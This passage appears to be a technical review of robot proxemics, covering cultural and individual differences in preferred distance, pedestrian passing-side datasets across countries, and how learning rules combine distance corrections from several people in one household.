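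A robot that brings tea has to hold the cup out in front of it. Suppose the owner in Naples taught her robot to stop at 50 cm while it held a cup, and the software stored the distance from the robot's body. The robot will also stop at 50 cm with its arms down, leaving more free space in front of her than she chose. If she taught it with its arms down, the cup may come much too close to her. The program has to store the robot's posture along with the distance so that it can adjust the distance when the posture changes.

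Gao and colleagues also worked through an example of how a robot could use their boundaries. The robot has its arms straight out and needs to get to 110 cm from a person. If it used 88 cm as its limit in every posture, it would reach the goal, but the model gives a 36% chance that the person would have stopped it. If it used the boundary for straight arms, it would halt at 147 cm and fail to reach the goal. If it then lowered its arms and went on, it could reach 110 cm with only an 8% chance of being stopped. So a designer can sometimes bring a robot closer to people by changing its posture, without asking them to tolerate more.

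A designer who chooses the 80% figure in this scheme accepts that the robot will come too close for one person in five. Based on the evidence above, people who are new to robots or dislike them are more likely to be in that fifth. They are also the least likely to own a robot and correct it.

### Small rooms and busy people

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, a narrow room made people uneasy but did not make them stop a robot sooner. Of the 41 participants, 36 felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room than in the wide one. They rated its approaches there as slightly less comfortable, and their pupils widened more, which can be a sign of arousal or mental effort. But on average they let the robot come about 4 cm closer in the narrow room, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

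Leichtmann and colleagues had obtained much the same result with a manufacturing robot in a corridor. Their experiment, with 72 participants, is one of the larger laboratory experiments on the subject and one of the more trustworthy, because the team registered its plan before collecting the data. They varied the size of the room and sometimes gave people a mental task while the robot approached. Neither change directly affected comfort distance, but smaller rooms and the mental task made people feel more aroused and less in control, and people who felt that way stopped the robot earlier.

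Leichtmann and colleagues treat this as an indirect effect of the room and recommend that robots keep farther away in stressful places. The claim that the room and task affected arousal is well supported, since the team changed both. There is weaker evidence that arousal made people want more space, because the team did not control who felt aroused, and those who did may have been nervous people who always want more space. In a virtual-reality study, *The Influence of Robot Descriptions and Distraction on Proxemics* (2025), distraction also raised discomfort, and people with several distractions at once were the least comfortable.

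This limits what a robot can learn from corrections. Someone cooking in a narrow kitchen may find the robot more unpleasant than someone reading in a large living room, yet both might stop it at the same distance. If stops are the only feedback, the program will treat the robot's approach as equally acceptable in both rooms. The owner would have to explain in words that it is more unpleasant in the kitchen.

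### How far apart two people's answers are

The printed results of Gao and colleagues also allow an estimate of something they did not set out to measure, which is how much of the variation belongs to the person. They give a standard error of about 7.55 cm for each average. With 41 people, that implies a standard deviation of 7.55 × √41, or about 48 cm, among stops made under the same conditions. Their test of the arm postures implies that one person's stops vary by about 21 cm from trial to trial, once the posture is allowed for. Variances add, so the two figures leave about 43 cm for steady differences between people:

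48² ≈ 43² + 21²

About four fifths of the variance therefore comes from differences between participants. If a robot uses the group's average to predict where one of these participants will stop it, its typical error (root mean square) is 48 cm. Using a single earlier stop by the same person, adjusted for posture, reduces the error to √2 × 21 cm, or about 30 cm. More stops would reduce it further.

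Both stops in this calculation come from the same session, a few minutes apart. People may vary more from day to day, so 30 cm is probably too optimistic for a home. But the participants, young adults aged 18 to 44 from one university community, differed from one another by much more than the average Argentine differs from the average American.

### Arab and German participants

Eresha and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which people from two cultures dealt with the same physical robots. They recruited 12 Arab and 12 German participants, half of them women in each group, and used two Nao robots, humanoids 56 cm tall. The robots were switched on but did not move or speak. Each participant imagined a friendly conversation and positioned its members on the floor. In one task, they placed a second robot at a comfortable distance from the first. In the other, they did the same and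 then took their own place as the third member of the group.

The Arab participants stood 65.8 cm from the robots on average (standard deviation 19.7 cm), closer than the Germans at 85.6 cm (standard deviation 26.3 cm), as Hall's division predicts. Eresha and colleagues report the difference as significant in a joint analysis of all the distances (*p* < .01), meaning that a gap this large would occur less than once in a hundred times if the groups did not really differ. A plain *t*-test on the two averages gives a *p* of about .05, with a margin of error that puts the gap anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 cm. A team would need about 166 people in each group to estimate the gap to within 5 cm either way.

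Even if 20 cm is exactly right, it is a poor guide to a single person. The formula for the overlap between two countries works here too, with a separate standard deviation for each group:

Φ(*d* / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²))

If preferred distances in both groups follow a bell curve, the German participant prefers the larger distance in Φ(19.8 / 32.9), or 73%, of random pairs of one German and one Arab. A robot that kept farther from every German than from every Arab would therefore get the order wrong in the other 27%.

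Both the German and the Arab participants placed two robots about 40 cm apart when no person was involved, and about 60 cm apart when a person joined them. If participants had treated their own distance as a rule for everyone in a conversation, the Germans should have placed the robots farther apart than the Arabs did. Eresha and colleagues suggest that neither group saw the robots as members of its own culture. Alternatively, participants may have been expressing what felt comfortable to themselves, since the instructions asked for their personal preference. In either case, the experiment shows that the groups have different habits of distance, but not that people expect robots to share them.

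"Arab" is also a broad label. Participants from Saudi Arabia, where respondents to the survey of 42 countries wanted a lot of room, might have reversed the result.

In a second experiment, the robots moved. They talked to each other in gibberish, then noticed the participant, walked over and said hello. They stopped 65 cm away in the "Arab" version and 85 cm away in the "German" one. Twelve Arabs and 12 Germans, mostly the same people as before, saw both versions. In each group, half preferred the Arab version and half the German one.

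Eresha and colleagues looked more closely at the participants who had noticed the difference in distance. Five of the six Arabs among them chose the Arab version, and four of the seven Germans chose the German one, with one undecided. Nine of the 12 who made a choice therefore preferred their own group's distance. Random choices would produce nine or more matches about 7% of the time, and the team picked out this subgroup only after the full results had shown nothing. They call the experiment inconclusive. The robots also sometimes lost track of people's faces and looked away, which some participants found rude, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them.

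About half of the participants had not noticed any difference in distance. The 20 cm that separated the two cultures in the first experiment was too little for them to see when a robot walked up. Their attitudes towards robots did predict their choice. People who preferred the closer version had scored 2.75 on a scale of negative attitudes towards robots, and people who preferred the farther version had scored 3.68. The two cultures' averages on that scale were almost the same, 3.19 and 3.25, so this was a difference between individuals.

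### Comparisons across more countries

*Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014) reports an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina about how a robot should approach a group of people. Participants generally wanted the robot to stay out of the intimate zone. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than the Americans did, and Argentinians answered much like the Americans.

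This is the opposite of what Hall's division, as later writers extended it, would predict, since Argentina counts as a contact culture and China as a noncontact one. The Argentine result is less surprising given the survey of distances between people, in which Argentina and the United States differed by only about 9 cm. The Chinese result conflicts with that survey too, because China was among the ten countries where people wanted the most distance from strangers. Chinese participants may have a looser norm for robots than for people. Or they may have felt more at ease with robots, in which case the difference has little to do with norms of distance. An online survey with about 60 people per country can't show which explanation is right, and no robot was approaching the participants when they answered.

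In *My Telepresence, My Culture* (2018), 774 people in the United States and India steered a simulated telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that lets someone attend a meeting remotely. The distances they kept between the robot and other people differed between the two countries, in line with earlier research on distances between people. A robot that learns from remote-control demonstrations could pick up such habits from its operators.

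The operator's habits may not suit the people in the room with the robot, and their perspective has received less attention. Prilla and Njoya Mouliom (2025) studied it in *Investigating the Influence of Cultural Backgrounds on Proxemics to Telepresence Robots*.

### Whether to set a robot by nationality

These comparisons give some reason to think that groups differ in the distance they want from a robot, but much less reason to think that norms of distance cause the difference. Volunteers from two countries can also differ in age, how they were recruited, the language of their instructions and how many robots they have encountered. Most researchers use nationality as a proxy for culture because it is easy to record, but it groups city and village residents together and is a poor guide to the culture of someone who grew up in one country and lives in another. The robots also vary between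 studies. The same person may want different distances from a silent machine 56 cm tall, an imagined robot in an online survey and a simulated screen on wheels, so two studies could disagree only because their robots differ.

Even if the differences are entirely cultural and the printed averages are right, knowing a participant's group would reduce a robot's error only slightly. In the first experiment by Eresha and colleagues, the typical error would be about 25 cm if the robot used one distance for all 24 participants and about 23 cm if it used separate averages for Arabs and Germans. In the survey of 42 countries, a fifth to a quarter of the variance in distances between people lies between countries, so knowing someone's country reduces the typical error by 3 or 4 cm.

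*CALM* estimates that using one earlier stop by the same person reduces the error in predicting their comfort distance by about 18 cm. The experiments used different robots and methods, so the centimetres are not strictly comparable, but the reduction is about 37%, against 8% for nationality in Eresha and colleagues' data. Nationality does not predict an individual's comfort distance well enough to be the basis for a robot's distance setting.

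Nationality could still serve as a first guess for someone the robot has never met, if the designer had good measurements for that country and that robot. Most countries have no such measurements, and where they exist, as in China, they can contradict the figures for distances between people. Lowering the arms and slowing down are safer first steps, because they seem to help most people whatever their nationality. The robot could then stop at a distance that nearly everyone accepts and come closer when asked. That would suit the guest from Boston. The owner in Naples would have to ask the robot to come closer on the first day, but it could then remember that she prefers 50 cm.

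## Recorded movement of pedestrians and robots in several countries

Recordings show how much room people leave and which side they pass on, whereas surveys and stop tests ask people how much room they want. A learning program can use these recordings to set a robot's default behavior, so a new robot may follow the customs of a street or campus its owner has never visited.

### From a recording to a robot

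A robot can learn by copying an operator. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, had four people drive two robots by joystick around the University of Texas at Austin, for 25 miles in all. The robots stored their sensor readings along with each joystick command, and a program learned to produce the command an operator would have given, a method called behaviour cloning. If the operators swing wide of people, the robot will too, even though nobody writes a distance into the program. Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, collected data from people instead of robots, using a sensor helmet that 13 people wore on walks in and around Washington DC. Ten of the walks were enough to teach two robots to avoid obstacles.

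Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of two operators was driving a robot along the same campus road. Given ten seconds of data, it was right 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that there is more than one acceptable way to drive among people. If so, a robot that copies one operator also learns that person's preferences. However, the test used only four drives, and the classifier's data included the surroundings as well as the driving, so it may have relied partly on differences between the days rather than between the operators.

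A program can also work out the weights in a cost function from such drives, which *SoGuDiff* (2026) describes as the alternative to setting them by hand.

The other common method is to predict where people will walk and plan around them. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Bi3*, used a planner of this kind. It predicts everyone's position for the next 4.8 seconds, simulates 2,000 possible paths and favours those with the lowest cost:

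cost = *a* × (distance to goal)² + *b* × (intrusion into personal space) + *c* × (leaving the workspace)

The designers choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, and the recording affects the robot through the model's predictions. If a model is trained on a street where people step aside for one another at the last moment, it will predict that the person ahead will step aside, so the intrusion term stays low and the robot drives on. With the same weights, the robot will come too close to people who don't step aside.

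One of the predictors in *Bi3* learned from ZARA1, a street recording from the University of Cyprus. People drive on the left in Cyprus, but on the right in Michigan and Toulouse, where the robots ran. Any habit of keeping left in the recording would have carried over to the robots. People in a pilot test rated the robot higher with this model than with one trained on another common recording, so any such habit did not obviously bother them.

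### Which side people pass on

The widest comparison of countries so far comes from a dataset released in July 2026. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, combined the work of eight teams in Germany, Japan, Singapore, Spain and the United States. The teams collected 29.35 hours of data from robots and 43.5 hours from overhead cameras, with about 72,000 pedestrian tracks. The Spanish team had no overhead camera, so the pedestrian comparisons cover only the other four countries.

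To find the passing side, the team took every pair of moving pedestrians who came within 4 m of each other and found the moment when they were closest. They then measured where one person was relative to the other's direction of travel. If two people meet head-on and both keep right, each has the other on their left, so a large share of closest approaches on the left means that people pass on the right.

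People passed on the right in Germany and at all three American sites. In Japan and Singapore they tended to pass on the left in open areas and wide corridors, but the tendency was weaker in narrow corridors. Marpally and colleagues conclude that pedestrians tend to pass on the side that local traffic drives on. They present the results as charts without percentages, so it is hard to tell how strong the tendency is in any of the countries.

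The Asian sites were also more crowded, and people there often walked in lanes, close behind one another. Crowding could hide a preference for one side, but it seems unlikely to reverse it from right to left, so the difference in passing side is better evidence of a local norm than a difference in speed or spacing would be.

"Keep right" is too simple a rule for a robot. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) showed 116 people in the United States and Canada sketches of a self-driving golf cart in an airport or shopping mall. When everyone in a corridor was walking the same way, participants who imagined themselves as pedestrians wanted the cart on the left, mainly because traffic rules put faster vehicles there. A robot that had learned only from oncoming pedestrians would overtake on the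 wrong side.

### How much room pedestrians leave

Marpally and colleagues used the same pairs to measure personal space. For each direction around a pedestrian, they averaged the distances at the moment of closest approach. In open areas, the space in front was similar across countries, though slightly smaller in Germany and slightly larger in the United States. In corridors, it was larger in the United States and Singapore, at nearly 2.5 m. At the three sites with data from both settings, people left less space at their sides in corridors than in open areas. The team warns against treating differences in side space as cultural, because corridors with the same label can have different widths.

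These figures do not measure the distance people find comfortable. The method ignores pairs who never come within 4 m, which limits how large an average can be. If people were scattered at random inside a circle of that radius, their average distance from the centre would be two thirds of 4 m, or about 2.7 m. An average of 2.5 m may therefore reflect the cut-off as much as people's preferences. Also, when the nearest person is straight ahead, the pedestrian is often following them, which is a different situation from facing someone who is about to speak.

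So the similarity in open areas is weak evidence that people in these countries want the same amount of room. It also doesn't contradict the survey of 42 countries, in which people marked a distance for a conversation. Designers can use the finding that, within a single site, a narrower space reduced side room regardless of country.

### Whether predictions carry over

If people walk differently in different countries, a model trained in one place should make larger errors in another. Marpally and colleagues trained five prediction models on ETH/UCY, a set of short outdoor recordings from ETH Zurich and the University of Cyprus that has long been used as a standard test. Each model received 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicted 20 possible paths for the next 4.8 seconds. The score is the average distance between the positions in the best prediction and the person's actual positions.

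All five models did worse on ACME than on the older recordings. AgentFormer's error rose from 0.23 m to 0.30 m, and the errors of the other four rose by 0.06 to 0.17 m. ACME includes many people standing still, who are easy to predict. For moving people alone, AgentFormer's error was 0.54 m, more than twice its error on the older recordings.

But culture isn't the only difference between the datasets. ETH/UCY was recorded entirely outdoors, while ACME includes corridors and a museum where visitors wander and stop. The datasets also differ in crowding, cameras and how the teams cleaned up the tracks. The published errors are pooled across all the sites, so they don't show whether the models did worse in Singapore than in Germany.

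Another result in the same paper suggests that errors can grow even within one country. ViNT, a model that steers a robot from camera images, had trained on the Texas drives among other data. Its predicted end point was off by 0.46 m on those drives, 0.85 m on ACME, which covers five countries, and 0.83 m on the helmet recordings from Washington. The Washington recordings were also made in the United States, though by people on foot. A fairer test would train a model on two of ACME's American sites, then compare its errors at the third with its errors abroad.

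### Michigan and Toulouse

*Bi3*, released in May 2026, makes the comparison in the laboratory. At the University of Michigan and at LAAS-CNRS, a research centre in Toulouse, pairs of people carried blocks across a 3.5 m by 3.5 m space to build towers while a robot drove back and forth between them. The dataset covers 74 people. Each pair worked around five versions of the robot, which differed only in how they predicted people's movements, and rated each version afterwards. The table gives the average discomfort on a nine-point scale, where a higher score means more discomfort.

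| How the robot predicted people | Michigan (17 people) | Toulouse (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It ignored them | 2.79 | 3.12 |
| They would stand still | 2.73 | 2.42 |
| They would keep their speed and direction | 2.87 | 2.35 |
| A model trained on ZARA1 | 3.00 | 2.28 |
| They would cooperate with the robot | 2.95 | 3.20 |

The model trained on ZARA1 was rated best in Toulouse but had the worst average in Michigan. The five Michigan averages are within 0.3 points of each other and come from 17 people, so their order could easily be due to chance.

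The user study behind the dataset has more people, 40 at each site. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), participants in Michigan moved more smoothly and directly and got more done than those in Toulouse, but reported more discomfort. The team also measured how much people and the robot changed course to avoid a collision. A positive score means moving out of the way, and a negative one means moving towards a more direct collision. People scored −0.04 in Michigan and +0.02 in Toulouse, while the robot scored +0.03 and +0.18, so the robot did more than the people to avoid collisions at both sites.

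That is a problem for robots that learn only from recordings of pedestrians. When two people meet in a corridor, both usually adjust their paths to avoid each other. A robot that expects people to do the same for it will often be wrong.

The difference between the sites is harder to explain because the robots also differed. Michigan used a Stretch, which is slim and weighs 24.5 kg, while Toulouse used a PR2, which is twice as wide and weighs 227 kg. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people gave way to the PR2 because of its size, but ignored the Stretch and reached around it. The Stretch then got stuck near the workstations and blocked people, which could explain the discomfort in Michigan. The Michigan group was also younger: 20 people were aged 18 to 22, compared with one in Toulouse. The team says it cannot separate the effect of the robot's build from the effects of culture or demographics.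 Running both robots at both sites would at least separate the effect of the robot from that of the site.

### An American robot in Israel

*Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) opens with a hypothetical robot from the United States working in a public space in Israel, where, according to the paper, a light touch between strangers is not unusual. People there would keep coming closer than the robot expected, and it would struggle to get through a crowd. A robot from Israel would seem too aggressive in the United States.

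In their experiment, which involved no robot, research assistants walked towards oncoming pedestrians on a campus and, about 1 m away, stepped to the left or right while looking either in that direction or in the opposite one. The team recorded 145 encounters in an American hallway and 100 on an Israeli pavement. The two people bumped into each other in about 2% of the American encounters and 38% of the Israeli ones.

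In the United States, 46% of encounters led to a bump, a brush or a sudden swerve when the assistant stepped left, and 31% when the assistant stepped right. Xiao and colleagues call this difference significant, but a simple test comparing the percentages gives a *p* of about .07. They found no clear difference in Israel, where people also drive on the right. If that result holds, driving side does not reliably predict how people walk.

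The Israeli figures are inconsistent. The table sorts the same 100 encounters once by gaze and once by side, but about 49 went smoothly in the first count and only about 18 in the second. Both counts give about 38 full bumps, so that figure is more trustworthy. Even so, hallways differ from pavements, and each country had its own assistants. If the Israeli assistants stepped aside a little later than those elsewhere, that alone would have caused more bumps.

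Nobody appears to have tried the experiment with a robot since. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PopNavShift*, cite the study as a comparison of people, but their own work is a simulation. They had a language model answer questions as 600 invented pedestrians, turned the answers into walking behaviour and ran three robot controllers among the simulated pedestrians. When they gave 202 of these pedestrians a deadline and changed nothing else, 8.6% of the rankings between controllers reversed when measured by the robot's travel time, and 22.4% reversed when measured by the pedestrians' average delay.

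The simulation left out demographic details, so it does not test the effect of culture. It does suggest that a designer who checks only how fast the robot reaches its destination could miss most of the problems that arise when the robot is used with a new population. To test the idea about Israel, researchers would need to train one controller on American recordings and another on Israeli ones, then run both on the same robot in both countries. If the idea is right, each controller should perform better in the country where its recordings were made.

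### What the designers chose

The people in these recordings did not choose what the robots would learn from them. Seven of ACME's eight sites are university campuses and the eighth is Miraikan, a science museum in Japan, so none is a home. The German pedestrians walked outdoors around the University of Bonn, so a robot that learned from them would learn little about how Germans move around a kitchen.

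The teams also looked for places and times with plenty of people. They told operators to choose a goal before setting off and, where possible, to keep well away from the robot so that it would seem to be driving itself. They discarded a stretch of recording if, for example, a pedestrian came over to talk to them. In Japan, both robots were suitcases that an operator walked with, and Marpally and colleagues note that people reacted mainly to the operator. In Singapore, the robot was a four-legged machine no more than 40 cm high. Using a model to compare the two countries' robot data would therefore partly mean comparing people's reactions to a traveller with luggage and to a robot dog.

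Instructions can also change how far people stay from others. Nguyen and colleagues often had the same person walk a route casually, normally and in a rush, because people's speed and distance from others may depend on how rushed they are. In the Texas recordings, two of the four operators had helped write the paper.

Japan and Singapore supply 81% of the pedestrian tracks in ACME, a dataset from several countries. If a model is trained on all the tracks, its training data will have about four from countries that drive on the left for every one from a country that drives on the right. The hours of robot driving are split almost evenly between the two groups, which could cause a worse problem. If operators steer left around an oncoming person in half the data and right in the other half, a program that averages them will steer straight ahead. The designer can avoid this by including each recording's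 country in the program's input.

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of guidelines, asks researchers to describe the intended context well enough for others to judge whether the results apply elsewhere. By that standard, "the United States" is too vague, and a useful description would be "an American campus corridor between classes". The guidelines list eight principles, seven of which are aims such as safety, comfort and politeness. The eighth, contextual appropriateness, is about how much weight each aim should get in a given situation. A hospital robot with an emergency drug can be less polite than one delivering the post, and people accept smaller distances in a crowd. The weights may also depend on culture, on individual abilities and backgrounds, and on whether people are walking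 alone or talking in a group. The principle does not specify who should set the weights, and in *Bi3* the researchers set them.

### What a robot can learn from its location

Francis and colleagues treat the choice between left and right as a convention, and advise that a robot learn and follow the local one. Golchoubian and colleagues describe one program with a fixed rule to keep right in hallways and another with an extra reward for passing on the correct side. *Look Further* (2026) describes a planner that adds an uneven penalty around each person, so that passing on the local side is penalized less. All three methods require the designer to know the side in advance, but a robotic wheelchair that Golchoubian and colleagues also mention learned it by watching pedestrians.

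A robot can quickly learn which side to pass on by watching people, if most of them share the same habit. Suppose 80% of people in a building pass on the right. If the robot observes nine separate encounters and follows the majority, it will choose correctly 98% of the time. If only 60% pass on the right, it needs about 100 encounters to be as reliable. People in a crowd follow one another, so a hundred people walking in two lanes would provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations. Where the locals have no clear habit, as may be true in Israel, a mistake matters less because they are used to meeting people on either side.

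How much distance to keep seems much less like a local convention than which side to pass on. In the recordings, distance varied with the width of the corridor, and in laboratory experiments people in the same room differed by tens of centimetres. More observations would give the robot a better average for passers-by, but it still wouldn't know what the next person wants. The robot in Naples could learn which side to pass on by watching the neighbours in the entrance hall, but not how close to come when bringing someone tea, because that depends on the person.

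## What a learning rule does with feedback from one person

Suppose the owner in Naples shares her flat with her sister, and the guest from Boston stays for a few weeks. The owner wants the robot to stop 50 cm away, her sister wants 70 cm and the guest wants 120 cm. The owner corrects the robot 40 times and her sister corrects it 5 times. The guest doesn't know he can correct it, so he pushes his chair back.

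### How much each person counts

Many learning programs minimise squared error, which here means the squared gap between the robot's distance and the distance someone asked for, added up over all the corrections. If person *i* gives *nᵢ* corrections and asks for *xᵢ* each time, the program picks the distance *d* that makes

Σ *nᵢ*(*d* − *xᵢ*)²

as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

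*d* = Σ *nᵢxᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ*

This is an average of people's distances, weighted by how often each person corrected the robot. In the flat, the owner has 89% of the weight, her sister 11% and the guest none, so the average is (40 × 50 + 5 × 70 + 0 × 120) / 45, or about 52 cm. The unweighted average of the three distances is 80 cm, the median is 70 cm and the most cautious choice is 120 cm.

More feedback from the same people would not help the guest. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. With unlimited feedback, a least-squares program gives each option its average score among the people it learned from, even if it cannot tell them apart. Averaging may be a fair way to combine their scores, but it leaves out everyone else. One correction from the guest would raise the distance by 1.5 cm, and he would need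 to make about 31 to bring it to 80 cm.

Some programs don't store old corrections and instead move the robot part of the way towards each new one:

*d* ← *d* + *η*(*x* − *d*)

With *η* at 0.2, a robot that has settled at the owner's preferred 50 cm stops at 63 cm after five corrections in a row from her sister. Recent feedback now counts for more than frequent feedback. If a guest asked for 120 cm three times in one evening, the robot would stop at 84 cm the next morning, and the owner would have to teach it again.

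People also correct a robot less once it suits them. At 52 cm, the owner has little reason to keep correcting it, but her sister still has reason to, so the weights may shift towards the sister over time. This only helps people who know how to correct the robot and feel entitled to do so.

### Starting from a default

A new robot starts with the designer's default and has to decide how quickly to abandon it. In Bayesian updating, the program starts with a belief about the right distance, called a prior, and combines it with the evidence. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and each correction equals the trainer's true preference plus random error with standard deviation *σ*. After *n* corrections with an average of *x̄*, the best estimate is

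(*m*/*s*² + *n x̄*/*σ*²) / (1/*s*² + *n*/*σ*²)

The example in the table uses a prior of 85.6 cm with a standard deviation of 26.3 cm, which are the German figures from the small floor experiment by Eresha and colleagues. The trainer wants 66 cm, the rounded Arab average from the same experiment. The table assumes that the error is 20 cm, that the trainer's corrections average exactly 66 cm, and that guests' preferences vary in the same way as the prior.

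| Corrections | Robot's distance | Standard deviation of its belief | Guests who find it too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6 cm | 26.3 cm | 50% |
| 1 | 73 cm | 16 cm | 68% |
| 5 | 68 cm | 8 cm | 75% |
| 20 | 66.6 cm | 4 cm | 77% |

The default has little influence, equal to that of *σ*²/*s*² corrections, or about 0.6 of one, because people differ so much. The 20 cm error is close to the trial-to-trial variation in *CALM*, the experiment with the walking humanoid, but other measurements vary less. In *The anisotropy of personal space* (Welsch, von Castell and Hecht, 2019), people who set their distance from another person twice usually varied by no more than 10 to 15 cm. If the error were 12 cm, a single correction would bring the robot to 69 cm.

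The default distance was too close for half the guests, because it was an average and half of people want more space than that. Training made this worse and also made the program more certain. The 4 cm in the last row is the program's uncertainty about what the trainer wants, and its uncertainty about what a guest wants should still be about 26 cm.

### How one preference becomes a rule for everyone

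A shared policy keeps the trainer's preferred distance from guests too, because it has no input for who is present. It learns a distance for each situation its inputs can distinguish, perhaps by the room, the robot's speed and whether the person is seated. If the trainer likes the robot to stop 50 cm away when she is seated, the policy learns to stop 50 cm from any seated person.

A robot can also learn from people pushing it instead of giving it a number. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method in which the robot has a list of features, such as its distance from an object, and a weight for each. When someone pushes the robot off its path, the program compares the features of the old and new paths and adjusts the weights in the direction of the change. If the new path passes farther from an object, the weight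 on distance from that object goes up. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes a method that limits unintended changes to other weights by assuming that each push is meant to change only one feature.

That does not help if the relevant feature is missing from the list. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person corrected a robot arm to keep a cup upright. The arm had no suitable feature, so its program changed how far from the table the arm carried the cup. A better version estimated how well its features explained each correction and learned little from corrections they explained badly. This safeguard would not protect the guest, because the distance feature explains a push to 50 cm well and nothing about the push suggests that it holds for only one person.

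People can teach a robot when a feature matters. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), they did this by answering questions about how a feature's importance changed with context, such as whether a stove was on or a cup was full. A designer could treat the person's identity as another piece of context.

The trainer's distance does carry some information about other people. If *ρ* is the share of the variation that two people have in common, the best guess for the second person, given that the first wants *x*, is

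*m* + *ρ*(*x* − *m*)

For compatriots, *ρ* is roughly 0.2 in the survey of 42 countries, so feedback from a trainer who prefers a distance of 66 cm should lower the robot's guess for a compatriot from 85.6 cm to about 82 cm. A program that doesn't take identity as an input lowers the guess to nearly 66 cm, a change about five times as large. Members of one family may be more alike than compatriots, which would justify a larger change. Collaborative filtering can estimate this similarity from many people's ratings.

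### When too close is worse than too far

Squared error treats 20 cm too close and 20 cm too far as equally bad. Suppose instead that each centimetre too close costs nine times as much as each centimetre too far. Let *F*(*d*) be the share of people who want a distance of *d* or less. Moving the robot back by one centimetre costs each of them 1 unit and saves everyone else 9 units. The best single distance is where these balance:

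*F*(*d*) = 9 × (1 − *F*(*d*))

so *F*(*d*) is 0.9. The robot should stop at the 90th percentile of people's preferences. With the German figures this is about 119 cm, or 53 cm more than the trainer wants, and she could no longer reach her tea.

The ratio of nine is an assumption. Welsch, von Castell and Hecht measured such a ratio for distances between people. They placed 24 students at 15 distances between 40 and 250 cm from a woman the students did not know, and told them to imagine asking her for directions. Discomfort on a 100-point scale rose by 1.35 points for each centimetre too close and 0.46 points for each centimetre too far, a ratio of 2.9. The paper also calls the slope 1.66 times steeper on the near side, but 1.66 seems to be the difference between two standardised slopes, whose ratio is also about three.

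At a ratio of 2.9 to one, the best single distance for everyone is the 75th percentile, or 103 cm. If these slopes applied to robots, moving from the trained 68 cm to 103 cm would cut a guest's average discomfort from 31 points to 15 but raise the trainer's from 1 point to 17.

Each student's ratings formed a V, with discomfort rising on both sides of one distance. The average curve looked flat from about 85 to 100 cm only because that distance differed between students. A designer who looked at the average would therefore overestimate the range of distances each person finds comfortable, although the 15 cm steps could have hidden a smaller range.

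Studies agree less about whether being too far away causes discomfort. *Psychological and physiological evidence for an initial ‘Rough Sketch’ calculation of personal space* found no such discomfort, although its measurements covered a wider range of distances, and suggests that the tasks or instructions may explain the difference. The students in Mainz had a reason to be near the other person because they were supposed to ask her something. Similarly, an owner needs the robot close enough to reach her tea, but a guest who wants nothing from the robot may lose nothing if it stays across the room. In that case, no ratio is large enough, and the robot should stay as far from him as its work allows.

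### Ways to combine several people

The table shows seven rules applied to the three people in the flat. Each error is the total difference between the robot's distance and the distance each person wants. In the fourth column, a centimetre too close counts three times as much as a centimetre too far, which is roughly the ratio from the students' ratings.

| Rule | Distance | Total error | Total error, too close × 3 | What the robot needs to know |
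|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every correction | 52 cm | 88 cm | 259 cm | Only the corrections |
| Owner decides | 50 cm | 90 cm | 270 cm | Which corrections are hers |
| Median | 70 cm | 70 cm | 170 cm | Each person's distance |
| Mean | 80 cm | 80 cm | 160 cm | Each person's distance |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 85 cm | 85 cm | 155 cm | The shortest and longest distances |
| Most cautious | 120 cm | 120 cm | 120 cm | The longest distance |
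| Separate settings | 50, 70 and 120 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | Each person's distance and who is present |

Counting every correction is almost the same as letting the owner decide, though nobody had to choose that policy. The median suits the sister exactly and has the smallest total error of any single distance when being too close and being too far count equally. If being too close counts three times as much, the median does worse than the mean, and the most cautious distance does best. That distance suits the guest but puts the robot 70 cm too far from the owner.

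Keeping a separate setting for each person avoids these trade-offs, but the robot has to recognise people and learn the distance each person prefers. A first-time visitor still gets the default distance. If the owner and a guest share a sofa, the robot may have to pick one distance for both.

People may misstate what they want if they know how the robot combines their answers. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the general problem of choosing one point on a line for several people. The midpoint of the extremes has the smallest worst-case error, 35 cm in the flat, but people can gain by exaggerating. If the guest claims to want 190 cm, the midpoint moves to the 120 cm he really wants. Under the mean, he would have to claim 240 cm to get the same result. He can't gain by lying under the median, because it stays at 70 cm whatever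 he asks for above that, and asking for less could only lower it. No one gains by lying if the robot uses the longest distance requested either, because the guest already gets what he wants and anyone who asks for more than he does moves the robot even farther from their own preference.

*Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) restates a result by the economist Hervé Moulin about rules that choose one point from people's answers. If such a rule treats everyone alike, never picks a point when another would suit somebody better and nobody worse, and never rewards lying, it must pick the median of people's answers and some fixed "phantom" answers. For three people there are two phantoms, which the designer can place anywhere. The robot stops at 120 cm if both phantoms are at 300 cm, at 50 cm if both are at zero, and at 90 cm if both are at 90 cm. So the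 designer still decides whether a rule that treats everyone alike favours people who want the robot close or people who want it far away.

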